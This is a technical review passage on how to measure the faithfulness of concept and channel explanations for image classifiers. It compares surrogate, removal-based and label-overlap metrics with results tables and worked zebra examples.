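Kumar and Ahuja then used the same network to score seven methods that find concepts without human labels, with five concepts per class. The methods were ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP, a sparse autoencoder, CDISCO, MCD and HU-MCD. CDISCO takes its directions from a singular value decomposition. MCD allows a concept to span several dimensions, and HU-MCD is a variant of MCD that finds its concepts in segments cut from the images. The last row repeats the fully random explanation from the sanity check, which had one concept per class.

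| Method | Top-1 match | Logit error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 3.40 | 0.932 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 3.28 | 0.882 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 3.19 | 0.878 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 3.33 | 0.628 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 2.60 | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 1.97 | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 1.04 | 0.195 |
| Fully random | 1.3% | 3.17 | 0.883 |

ICE has nearly perfect class agreement, but its probability error shows that its explanations put 63% of the probability on the wrong classes on average. CRAFT's explanations match the network's class nine times out of ten, but their probabilities are about as far off as those of random directions. Four of the seven methods have a larger logit error than the random explanation. The best method, the sparse autoencoder, still puts a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful.

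These explanations were designed for a narrower task than the one the benchmark tests. ICE, CRAFT, CDISCO, MCD and HU-MCD find separate concepts for each class, using only images of that class. When such a method scores a photograph of a dog for the class "zebra", it applies directions fitted only to zebras. Kumar and Ahuja give this as one reason for the poor results. It may not matter to someone who only wants to know which patterns raised the zebra score of a zebra. But the network chooses a class by comparing all the scores, so an explanation that gets the other classes' scores wrong can't show why the network didn't choose them.

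Their other reason is that ICE, MCD and HU-MCD reproduce the logits fully only when the residual is included. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja set the residual to zero because a reader can't interpret it. ConceptSHAP may have been at an unnecessary disadvantage, because they modified a third-party version and had it look for 100 shared concepts, of which each class kept the five most important.

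The ranking changes somewhat between networks. On VGG11, an older and simpler convolutional design, the sparse autoencoder is again the best method, but its probability error is 0.567. Its logit error is only 0.47, less than half its logit error on ResNet-50, so a small logit error can occur alongside a large probability error. On InceptionV3, ICE's top-1 match falls to 50.3%.

Adding concepts doesn't reliably improve the score. When Kumar and Ahuja raised the number of concepts per class, CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and both levelled off, which suggests a natural point to stop adding concepts. ICE's scores on Zhang and colleagues' own measure, by contrast, rose with the number of concepts. Using more directions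 to rebuild a feature map can hardly make the reconstruction worse, but each new concept also brings an importance value, which SURF uses as given.

SURF applies only to the final layer, as its designers acknowledge. The part of the network that follows an earlier layer is not a weighted sum, so a linear surrogate would give a poor score even to a perfect description of that layer. Explaining an earlier layer therefore still requires choosing between a complex surrogate, which may raise the score by making up for gaps in the explanation, and a simple one, which may lower the score even when the explanation is good.

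### Clusters as a surrogate

Several methods avoid the network's head altogether by building a simple classifier on the features of a layer. In Liu and Arık (2020), *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, the features are clusters. For each of four layers of a ResNet-56, a trained encoder compresses the activations to 20 numbers and assigns the image to 15 clusters, with a probability for each. The surrogate then looks up how often each class occurred among the training images in each cluster:

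$$p(y \mid x) \propto \sum_{k=1}^{15} p(y \mid \text{cluster } k)\; p(\text{cluster } k \mid x)$$

The surrogate averages the result over the four layers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, it agreed with the network on 92.3% of the test images and 100% of the training images, which also supplied the class frequencies. On CIFAR-100 with its 20 broad labels, the same method reached a fidelity of only 61%. The network classified just 59% of those images correctly, and the surrogate 51%.

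Liu and Arık explain a decision to users by showing the training images closest to the new one in the compressed space. The same encoder produces these neighbours and the clusters, but the fidelity score covers the clusters, the probabilities and the averaging, which the user doesn't see. By Kumar and Ahuja's second requirement, the score therefore describes the surrogate more than the explanation shown to the user. In a user study on photographs of magnetic tiles, people's trust in the network's predictions averaged 3.91 out of 5 when they saw such neighbours with the predicted label, and 2.59 when they saw random training images. This result measures how persuasive the neighbours are rather than fidelity.

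### Rules over channels

*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) presents CoReX, a method whose surrogate is a set of logical rules about the last convolutional layer. For each image, CoReX traces the output back through the network to find the channels that contributed most, and marks the image regions where they contributed. It then records the regions' relative positions and passes this record to Aleph, a rule learner. One resulting rule classifies an image as a teapot if a spout lies to the right of a handle. People choose the names "spout" and "handle" by looking at example images, because Aleph's input identifies the channels only by number.

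The rules' fidelity, measured as class agreement, ranged from 0.986 to 1.0 across ten experiments. Such scores are easy to reach with Aleph because it searches for rules that cover all the images the network assigns to the class and none of the others, and adds any image that no rule covers to the list as a separate case. Finzel and colleagues also seem to have scored the rules on the same images from which Aleph learned them. Their "test" images were new to the network, but Aleph learned a separate set of rules for them. As with the unlimited tree, the agreement could come largely from memorised cases.

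They ran a second test that doesn't depend on the rule learner. They set channels in the network to zero and measured its F1 score, which combines how many images of a class the network finds with how often it is right when it names that class. They first switched off only the channels that had fallen below their relevance threshold, and then also those that appear in the rules. These are the results for four pairs of classes, on training images:

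| Task | Fidelity of the rules | F1 without irrelevant channels | F1 without rule channels as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact or scrambled faces | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Female or male faces | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.944 |
| Teapots or vases | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tumour or healthy tissue | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

Fidelity is almost the same in all four rows, but the network's dependence on the channels in the rules varies. The rules for faces have the lowest fidelity, yet the network needs the channels they use. The rules for tissue match the network on every image, but removing their channels doesn't make the network perform any worse. Part of the difference may be due to the number of channels, since the face rules use 44 and the tissue rules only six. Other channels may also carry the same information as the removed ones and compensate for their loss. Finzel and colleagues consider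 the results strong support for their rules overall, but acknowledge that the teapot and tissue cases don't fit.

### Fidelity between successive levels

All of these scores compare an explanation with the final output. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras (2024), in *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks*, add a score for the intermediate steps. Their network, ExplaiNet, has a function in its layers that strengthens the most active channel at each position relative to the others. The explanation records the order of the strongest channels at each position, and an algorithm from DNA analysis groups these orders into recurring patterns called motifs. Each level of the network is then represented as a grid with one motif's identifying number at each position.

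Fidelity to output is the usual class agreement, here between the network and a simple probabilistic classifier, naive Bayes, that predicts the class from the motifs at a level. Fidelity of cause to effect compares a level with the one before it. The explainer looks at the motifs in the small region that feeds into a position and infers which motif should appear there. If m_i is the motif that does appear and m̂_i the inferred one, then over n observed effects

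$$\text{FCE} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} [\,m_i = \hat{m}_i\,]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras computed both scores for an 18-layer network that reads handwritten digits with an accuracy of 99.58%:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to output (%) | 9.8 | 9.9 | 17.3 | 17.9 | 53.0 | 80.9 | 98.2 | 99.6 |
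| Fidelity of cause to effect (%) | – | 92.5 | 70.0 | 92.4 | 88.9 | 98.7 | 88.5 | 69.3 |

The two scores diverge at levels 2 and 8. At level 2, the explainer infers most motifs correctly from level 1, but its class predictions from them are no more accurate than guessing among ten digits. At level 8, the last level, it almost always predicts the same class as the network but infers nearly a third of the motifs incorrectly from level 7. An explanation of level 8 alone would therefore have excellent fidelity but would poorly explain how that level's features arise.

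Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras take the low scores at early levels to mean that the presence of a single early feature is not a causal reason for the output. The low scores could also come from the surrogate. The network computes its answer from the early levels, so their full activations must hold enough information to identify the digit. Reducing 16 channels to a motif number loses some of that information, and naive Bayes loses more because it uses which motifs occur but not where. A 7 and a 4, for example, may contain much the same short strokes in different places. The score of 9.8% doesn't show how much information each step loses, so a weak surrogate may be making the explanation look worse than it is. The cause-to-effect score, despite its name, measures how well one level predicts the next, and nobody tested whether changing a cause changes the effect.

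### When a simple model would match as well

A surrogate trained on a layer's features can also score well because most of the task is easy. Suppose a network is right on 90% of images, a surrogate is right on 84%, and the two agree on 94%. Every disagreement is then on an image that the network gets right and the surrogate gets wrong. If a plain model trained on the labels alone would also be right on 84%, the surrogate has reproduced none of the network's advantage over that model, yet its fidelity is still 94%. The cluster surrogate of Liu and Arık could have the same problem, since it was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the network on CIFAR-10 and disagreed with it on 7.7% of the images.

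The same can happen when the output is a number, such as a person's age, and the surrogate is a linear model fitted to the network's outputs. Suppose the outputs have a variance of 100 and the linear model's mean squared error against them is 5. The linear model then explains 95% of the variance, which suggests that the network is nearly linear. But if the network's mean squared error against the true values is 2, and the two errors are unrelated, the linear model's error against the true values is 7, three and a half times as large. The network's greater accuracy comes from the 5% of variance that the linear model doesn't explain. Scoring a plain model, trained without access to the network, against the same outputs would show how much of the 95% required an explanation of the network.

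## Fidelity measured by removing channels or concepts

When an explanation only ranks the parts of a layer, researchers can test the ranking by removing parts and running the rest of the network. If the ranking is right, removing the top-ranked parts should change the output most. This test doesn't require training a surrogate, because the network's own head produces the outputs.

The difficulty here is defining what it means to remove a concept. Kumar and Ahuja list how earlier work did it. ACE paints a concept's pixels grey, and MCD fills them in with plausible image content. One of CDISCO's two measures zeroes the weights associated with a concept. CRAFT zeroes the concept inside the layer, without changing the image or the weights.

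### Deletion and insertion curves

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) takes two tests that others had designed for pixels and applies them to concepts.

1. Factorise the layer's activations into concept directions and concept scores, and rank the concepts by importance.
2. Rebuild the activations from all the concepts, run the head and record the class score.
3. Set the top concept's score to zero, rebuild and run the head again. Continue down the ranking until no concept is left. The recorded class scores form the deletion curve.
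4. Start again with every concept at zero and add them back in the same order. This gives the insertion curve.

A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early. The area under each curve, which here means its average height, summarizes the curve as one number.

Suppose a linear head gives a photograph a zebra score of 7. Stripes contribute 4, legs 2, grass 1 and sky −1, and the constant adds 1. One explanation ranks the concepts correctly, and another swaps stripes and grass.

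| Concepts removed or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, correct ranking | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Deletion, swapped ranking | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Insertion, correct ranking | 1 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6.0 |
| Insertion, swapped ranking | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 4.5 |

The deletion curve rises at the last step because sky lowers the "zebra" score. The deletion and insertion scores add up to 8 at each step, and so do the areas under the two curves for each ranking. With a linear head this sum is always constant, so the insertion curve adds no information to the deletion curve. With a nonlinear head the sum can vary between steps, so the insertion curve can add information.

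The CRAFT experiments used the curves to compare two ways of ranking the same concepts. The older one, TCAV, takes the slope of the class score along a concept direction. The new one, the total Sobol index, comes from sensitivity analysis. It multiplies every concept score by its own random number M between 0 and 1 and observes how the output Y varies:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

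M with the subscript ∼i stands for all the random numbers except the i-th. The numerator is the average variance that remains when only concept i can vary, so the index includes the concept's effects in combination with others. The test used a ResNet-50V2 and 100,000 ImageNet photographs, with five repetitions. The Sobol ranking produced steeper curves than the TCAV ranking, including when the concepts came from other factorisations such as PCA.

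The Sobol index has an advantage over the slope in the deletion test because it is measured in almost the same way, by scaling concepts down towards zero and recording the effect. The slope ignores how active the concept is in the image. But the Sobol ranking can still be wrong. For a linear head, a concept's Sobol index is its squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. Squaring removes the sign, so grass and sky tie in the zebra example, although one supports the class and the other opposes it.

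### Removing channels from a scene classifier

Channels need no factorisation, so researchers can remove them directly. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They then removed channels from the last convolutional layer, which has 512 channels, by setting their outputs to zero without retraining the network.

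For each kind of scene, they ranked the channels by how much accuracy on training images fell when they removed each one alone. They then tested the removal of whole groups on held-out images. The table gives their results for "ski resort". The middle column is accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, on a balanced set where guessing scores 50%. The last column is accuracy over all 365 scenes, where guessing scores 0.27%.

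| Channels removed | Ski resort or not | All scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 channels tests whether the network needs them, and removing the other 492 tests whether the 20 are enough. For ski resorts, the 20 channels are nearly both necessary and sufficient. The pattern holds across the 365 scenes. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important channels lowers accuracy for that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowers it by only 3.6 points.

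The last column is a control. If setting 20 channels to zero disrupted the head in general, accuracy on the other scenes would have fallen too, but it barely changed. The damage is specific to the class for which Bau and colleagues chose the channels.

A removal test can easily miss an effect if it measures the wrong output. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing any one channel hardly affects overall accuracy but can greatly reduce accuracy on individual classes. For more than half of the channels in the fifth convolutional layer, this drop was over 10%, and the largest was 50%. A deletion score averaged over all classes would have made nearly every channel look unimportant.

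Bau and colleagues ranked the channels by removing them, so the experiment doesn't test an independent explanation. They found that the effect of removal is concentrated in a few channels and carries over to new images. The channels an explainer identifies as important for "ski resort" could be checked against such a ranking.

### Correlating importance with the output change

Deletion curves use only the order of the importances. μFidelity also uses their sizes. Fel and colleagues applied it to concepts in the same 2023 paper in which they compared PCA, NMF and k-means. One picks many random sets S, each with m concepts, and for each set compares the sum of the importances φ with the change in output when those concepts are set to zero:

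$$\mu F = \underset{|S| = m}{\rho}\left(\sum_{i \in S} \varphi_i,\;\; g(u) - g(u_{S \to 0})\right)$$

Here u holds the concept scores of one image, g(u) is the head's class score for the rebuilt activations, and ρ is the Pearson correlation over the sets. The best possible value is 1.

In the zebra example, removing two concepts at a time lowers the score by 6 (stripes and legs), 5 (stripes and grass), 3 (stripes and sky), 3 (legs and grass), 1 (legs and sky) or 0 (grass and sky). An explanation that gives the four true contributions has a μFidelity of 1, and so does one that doubles them all, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. An explanation that swaps the values for legs and grass has a μFidelity of 0.92.

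Infidelity penalises errors of scale as well. It comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, a separate work from the completeness paper with the same first author. Applied to concepts, it is

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I \cdot w - (g(u) - g(u - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The random change to the concept scores is I, and w holds each concept's importance per unit of change. The measure is the average squared difference between the change the explanation implies and the change that occurs, so 0 is the best value. When this random change removes a set of concepts completely, I·w is the sum of their contributions.

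For the six pairs above, the doubled importances have an infidelity of 13.3 and the swapped ones 0.67. μFidelity ranks these two explanations in the opposite order. The appropriate measure depends on what readers are meant to learn from the explanation. If they are told that stripes added 8 points to a score of 7, the measure should take scale into account, because scale is part of what they are told.

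### Why several methods tie at the last layer

At a linear final layer, Fel and colleagues prove that four methods of computing importance all reach a μFidelity of exactly 1:

- Gradient × Input multiplies the slope of the class score along a concept by the concept's score.
- Integrated Gradients averages the slope while all the concepts grow from zero to their actual scores, then multiplies by the score.
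- Occlusion removes one concept at a time and records the change in output.
- RISE masks concepts at random and averages the outputs over the masks that keep the concept in question.

The proof is short. If V_i is the direction of concept i and W holds the weights of the class, the class score is

$$g(u) = \sum_i u_i\,(V_i \cdot W) + b$$

Removing a set S of concepts therefore lowers the score by the sum of u_i(V_i · W) over S, regardless of which other concepts are present. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so the first three methods all assign each concept a multiple of u_i(V_i · W). RISE assigns half of u_i(V_i · W) plus an amount that is the same for every concept. When the sets are of equal size, this amount adds the same constant to every sum. Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number does not change a correlation.

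The four methods also rank the concepts in the same order, and Fel and colleagues show that this order is optimal for deletion and insertion. With a linear head, the score falls fastest when the concepts with the largest contributions are removed first.

Neither μFidelity nor the two curves can therefore rank these four methods at the final layer, and a perfect score there carries little information. Other methods score lower because of how their formulas simplify on a linear head. The plain slope and SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over noisy copies, both reduce to V_i · W, so they give a concept the same importance in every image, however weakly it is present. VarGrad uses the variance of the slope over noisy copies. The slope is constant on a linear head, so VarGrad gives every concept an importance of zero.

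The formula also holds for any directions V, including random ones. If someone replaced the stripes and legs with random directions and computed their importances by Occlusion, μFidelity would still be 1, because it compares the importances with the head's output on the rebuilt activations, not with the network's original output. Testing whether the concepts capture what the network computes requires a separate measure, such as ICE's or SURF.

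The theorem does not hold away from the final layer, and the methods differ there. Fel and colleagues evaluated eight methods at four stages of a ResNet-50. On average, deletion, insertion and μFidelity all improved towards the end of the network, which they take as a reason to explain the last layer. Because the choice of layer affects the score, a difference between two methods tested at different layers can be due to the layers rather than the methods.

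### Comparing saliency maps at the same layer

Comparisons of saliency maps often had this flaw. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, usually draws its heatmap from the last convolutional layer, while most gradient methods assign importance to the pixels. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) points out that this makes Grad-CAM's task easier, since it explains only the short head. Heatmaps from late layers are also likely to be better localised.

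Any such method also works at another layer if we treat everything before that layer as preprocessing and ask how much each number in the feature map contributed to the head's output. Rao and colleagues did this at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer of VGG19 and ResNet-152.

They scored the heatmaps by localisation instead of removal. They built two-by-two grids of photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, then measured the share of positive importance that fell on the photograph of the class being explained. A heatmap that spreads importance evenly scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 1. They collected 2,000 heatmaps per method in each setting. When they compared the methods at the same layer, the apparent differences between some of them essentially vanished.

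The algebra of the final layer probably explains part of this. ResNet-152 has the same kind of head as ResNet-50. Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion all assign channel c at position p an importance of w_c a_c(p)/N, where w_c is the class weight for the channel, a_c(p) is its value at p, and N is the number of positions in the grid. Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, adds up the channels and drops negative results, so it gives the same map without the negative parts. The differences that people attributed to these methods at their usual layers came largely from how much of the network each method had to explain.

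It doesn't follow that everyone should use the last layer, because a heatmap drawn there leaves most of the network unexplained.

### No neutral value for "removed"

Kumar and Ahuja reject removal tests altogether. Their first objection is that nobody knows how to delete a concept without leaving traces of it or disturbing other concepts. Tests usually set the concept's value to zero, but zero is also a value, so this doesn't necessarily remove the concept.

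Suppose a "foliage" concept has a score of 3 in a zebra photograph, and each unit of that score adds 1 to the network's zebra score. Setting the foliage score to zero lowers the zebra score by 3, so foliage has an importance of 3. If foliage also scores 3 in every other photograph, replacing its score with the average changes nothing, so its importance is 0. Both values are correct, but the first measures how much foliage adds to the zebra score, and the second measures how much it distinguishes this photograph from the others.

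Zero means different things in different factorisations. In NMF it means that the concept is absent, but in PCA, which measures from the average activation, it means that the concept is present to an average degree. Comparing deletion curves for NMF and PCA concepts therefore also compares two kinds of removal.

According to Kumar and Ahuja, averaging the output over the values the feature could plausibly take would be more accurate, but this takes a lot of computation when there are many dimensions. Another option is to insert the value from a different image, as interchange interventions do.

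Rao and colleagues cut connections so that they don't have to choose a replacement value. In their DiFull test, the four photographs of a grid pass separately through the convolutional layers and through separate copies of the head. The class score for one photograph then cannot depend on the other three, so any importance a heatmap assigns to them must be false. Blanking out pixels doesn't guarantee this, because the shape and position of the blank patch can still influence the network.

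Two opposite corners of each grid hold photographs of the same class. This makes it possible to detect methods that highlight anything typical of the class, whether or not the network used it. In one example, Grad-CAM highlights a butterfly in a corner that has no connection to the score. DiFull can identify such errors definitively, but it can't rank the regions that do matter, and it applies to a network rebuilt for the purpose.

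### Inputs the head has never received

Kumar and Ahuja's second objection is that removing a channel or concept may produce a feature map unlike any the network produced during training, and a highly non-linear head can react to it unpredictably. A large change in output may then reflect how unusual the input is more than how important the removed part was. They cite work in which attackers modified a model's behaviour on such unusual inputs so that explanations no longer showed which features it relied on for ordinary ones.

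This objection matters little at the final layer, because a linear head applies the same weighted sum to an unusual feature map as to any other. It matters more earlier in the network. Kumar and Ahuja did not include removal tests in their sanity check, so their case against these tests rests on argument and on evidence from pixel-based explanations.

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). It removes the pixels that an explainer ranks highest in each training image, then retrains the network on the altered images. Since the retrained network has seen images with missing parts, if its accuracy falls, it is probably because those parts held useful information.

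Three years later, Rong and colleagues found a flaw in ROAR, which *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes. The pattern of removed pixels can reveal the class. If an explainer accurately marks the outline of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the retrained network can learn to recognise. Accuracy then stays high, so a good explainer gets a bad score. ROAR also requires a new training run for every explainer.

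Zheng and colleagues keep the idea of preparing the network for missing parts but separate it from the explainers. They fine-tune a copy of the network once, on images from which they remove parts at random. The random pattern contains no information about the class, and the same copy serves every explainer. For the test itself they use two scores:

- Fid⁺ is the accuracy on intact images minus the accuracy after removing top-ranked parts. A high value is good.
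- Fid⁻ is the accuracy on intact images minus the accuracy after removing low-ranked parts. A low value is good.

They remove only a random sample of these parts, and never more than the copy was fine-tuned to handle. For example, suppose an image has 1,000 parts and fine-tuning removed up to 10% of them. If an explanation marks 400 parts as important and the plan is to remove half of those, they remove only 100 parts instead of 200.

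To check the measure, Zheng and colleagues built explanations with a known ranking. They took heatmaps from an established explainer and replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of them with noise, so more noise should mean a worse score. The table shows how well four measures recovered this order for ResNet classifiers when the test removed top-ranked pixels. R-Fidelity is an earlier measure that removes random samples but does no fine-tuning. A value of −1 means the order is fully correct, and +1 means it is fully reversed.

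| Images and explainer | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, plain removal and ROAR both rank the noisier heatmaps above the better ones, and ROAR almost exactly reverses the correct order. F-Fidelity does best overall, but R-Fidelity matches it in three of the four rows, so most of the improvement seems to come from removing less at a time. Fine-tuning makes a clear difference only in the hardest case, where the order is still imperfect.

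When the test instead kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the others, all four measures recovered the order in every row. In these experiments, whether the test removed or kept the top-ranked pixels therefore mattered more than which measure it used.

The scores may also help decide how many parts an explanation should include. Zheng and colleagues prove that their version of Fid⁺ rises as the explanation grows, until it includes as many parts as the most influential group contains, and eventually falls. They make the idealised assumptions that the parts fall into groups whose members have equal influence and that the explainer ranks the parts correctly.

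These image experiments removed pixels, not channels or concepts. The obvious counterpart would be to fine-tune a head on feature maps with random gaps. Retraining and fine-tuning also both produce a score for a modified network, which better masks can't fix. The more the modification changes how the network uses its features, the less the score applies to the network people want explained.

### Redundant channels

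Removing a part that matters can leave the output unchanged if another part does the same job. Suppose a head computes 6 × max(a, b), where a and b are two channels that respond to stripes and have a value of 1. Removing either channel leaves the score at 6, so Occlusion gives both an importance of zero. The deletion curve runs 6, 6, 0 and the insertion curve runs 0, 6, 6, so the first channel seems to do nothing in one and everything in the other. Here the two curves together reveal the redundancy, while either one alone would mislead.

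Removing groups of channels helps for the same reason, and some of the results above show whether redundancy was present. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important channels for "ski resort", the network performed near chance with the remaining 492. Evidently, the network could not use those channels to replace the removed ones without retraining. In contrast, spare channels could explain why removing the channels in Finzel and colleagues' teapot rules did no harm.

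Retraining makes this problem worse. Bau and colleagues mention studies of network compression in which retraining restored overall accuracy after many channels were removed. A retrained network can learn to rely on features that the original barely used. If ROAR removes the stripes from every zebra and accuracy stays high, the retrained network may just be recognising zebras by their manes. Removal without retraining tests what the network uses, though it may confuse the network. Retraining turns this into a test of which information in the images is irreplaceable, and the result depends on the images as much as on the network.

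### A test with known explanations

The noise test of Zheng and colleagues establishes which of two heatmaps should score higher, but not what score a correct explanation should get. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues addressed this by using decision trees in place of a neural network. A tree's decision can be followed from root to leaf, so the correct explanation of each output is known exactly. They ran two experiments, each with 52,000 synthetic images of 128 × 128 pixels, and used existing fidelity metrics to score the exact explanations.

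None of the metrics gave a perfect fidelity score, though all of them should have. Even the best differed by 30% from the value for a perfect explanation. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

Some of the deviation may come from the difference between a tree and a convolutional network. A tree's output changes in jumps, so altering an important pixel has no effect until its value crosses a threshold, and a metric designed for gradual change will count this as an error. But convolutional networks with non-linear heads also respond unevenly to removal, and their correct explanations are unknown, so a score of 0.7 from such a metric could belong to a poor explanation or a perfect one.

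## Fidelity of the labels given to single channels

A label such as "wheel" implies that the channel should respond where there are wheels and stay near zero elsewhere. The label's fidelity is how well it predicts the channel's activations. Neither a rebuilt feature map nor a deletion curve can test the label directly, because it doesn't imply any class score. In the general formula, the channel's activation replaces the network's output, and the surrogate is whatever turns the word into a predicted activation, such as a set of photographs in which people have outlined the wheels.

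### Overlap between a channel and a concept

The best-known score of this kind comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for over a thousand colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. Labelling channel k takes four steps:

1. Run every image through the network and find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all grid positions.
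2. Enlarge each of the channel's grids to the size of the image, and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels form the mask M_k(x).
3. Compare the mask with L_c(x), the pixels labelled with concept c, by computing the intersection over union (IoU) across the whole data set.
4. Give the channel the label with the highest IoU.

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

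Suppose there are 1,000 images of 10,000 pixels each. The channel's mask covers 50,000 of the 10 million pixels, the "wheel" labels cover 80,000, and 26,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 50,000 + 80,000 − 26,000 = 104,000, so the IoU is 26,000 / 104,000 = 0.25.

Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04. In the example, about 5,000 shared pixels would be enough, so nine tenths of a "wheel detector's" strongest responses could fall on something else. Chance alone would give about 400 shared pixels and an IoU of 0.003. An IoU of 0.04 therefore indicates a loose association.

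The fixed threshold also limits the IoU a channel can reach for common concepts. If sky filled 20% of the pixels, a channel that responded only to sky would have an IoU of at most 0.025. A channel that responds to something Broden has no label for can't score well either, however consistently it responds.

### Combining labels with AND, OR and NOT

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) replaced single-word labels with logical formulas. The search starts with the ten single concepts that have the highest IoU. It combines each with every other concept using AND, OR or AND NOT, then keeps the ten best results and repeats.

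For example, suppose the wheel channel also responds to clocks, which cover 20,000 pixels, 14,000 of them in the mask. The label "wheel OR clock" then shares 40,000 pixels with the mask, and the IoU rises from 0.25 to 0.36. If 30,000 of the wheel pixels belong to bicycles and only 1,000 of those are in the mask, the label "(wheel OR clock) AND NOT bicycle" raises the IoU to 0.48.

Mu and Andreas labelled the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The mean IoU was 0.059 when each label was a single word and 0.099 when labels could combine up to ten terms. One channel's single-word label, "bullring", had an IoU of 0.05, which rose to 0.12 with three terms and 0.17 with ten. The ten-term label lists eight kinds of sports ground and excludes football fields and railings.

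A person would shorten that formula to "sports fields, but not football", but 0.17 is the full formula's score, and nobody scored the short version. Some of the increase in IoU from allowing more terms is also automatic, because every short formula remains available and the best IoU therefore can't fall. Even the higher average, 0.099, is modest. If the mask and the labelled area are equally large, it means that their overlap covers 18% of each.

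Some formulas are long because Broden has no label for what the channel detects. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a channel that responds to vertical rails. After inspecting 128 channels by hand, Mu and Andreas judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

The search can also miss the best formula because it discards concepts that would only be useful in a later combination. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that estimates how high an IoU each partial formula could still reach, so it can skip those that cannot lead to the best formula. When the concepts overlapped, 10 to 40% of the formulas from the older search were not the best available.

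### What the weaker activations contribute

All of these labels describe the top 0.5% of a channel's activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a channel's influence comes from its strongest responses. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how this changed the accuracy and the loss on every image. If I_k(x) is the average of the two effects for image x, the share due to the fraction β of images with the strongest activations is

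$$\text{TI}_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top } \beta} |I_k(x)|}{\sum_{x} |I_k(x)|}$$

| Images included, strongest first | Share of effect, all layers | Share of effect, last block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

Images in the top 0.2% each matter about eight times as much as an average image, but they are too few to account for much of the total.

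This matters more because a channel's weak activations often represent different concepts from its strong ones. Channel 136 in the last block responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs. The label "snow" is accurate for the images that most labelling methods use, but it is wrong as an explanation of the channel's moderate activation on a photograph of a dog.

### Predicting the full range

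One remedy is to keep the logical formulas and find a separate one for each band of activations, as La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, propose. Oikarinen and Weng object that five bands add up to 15 concepts per channel, which interact in complicated ways. They use a weighted sum instead:

$$\hat{a}_k(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

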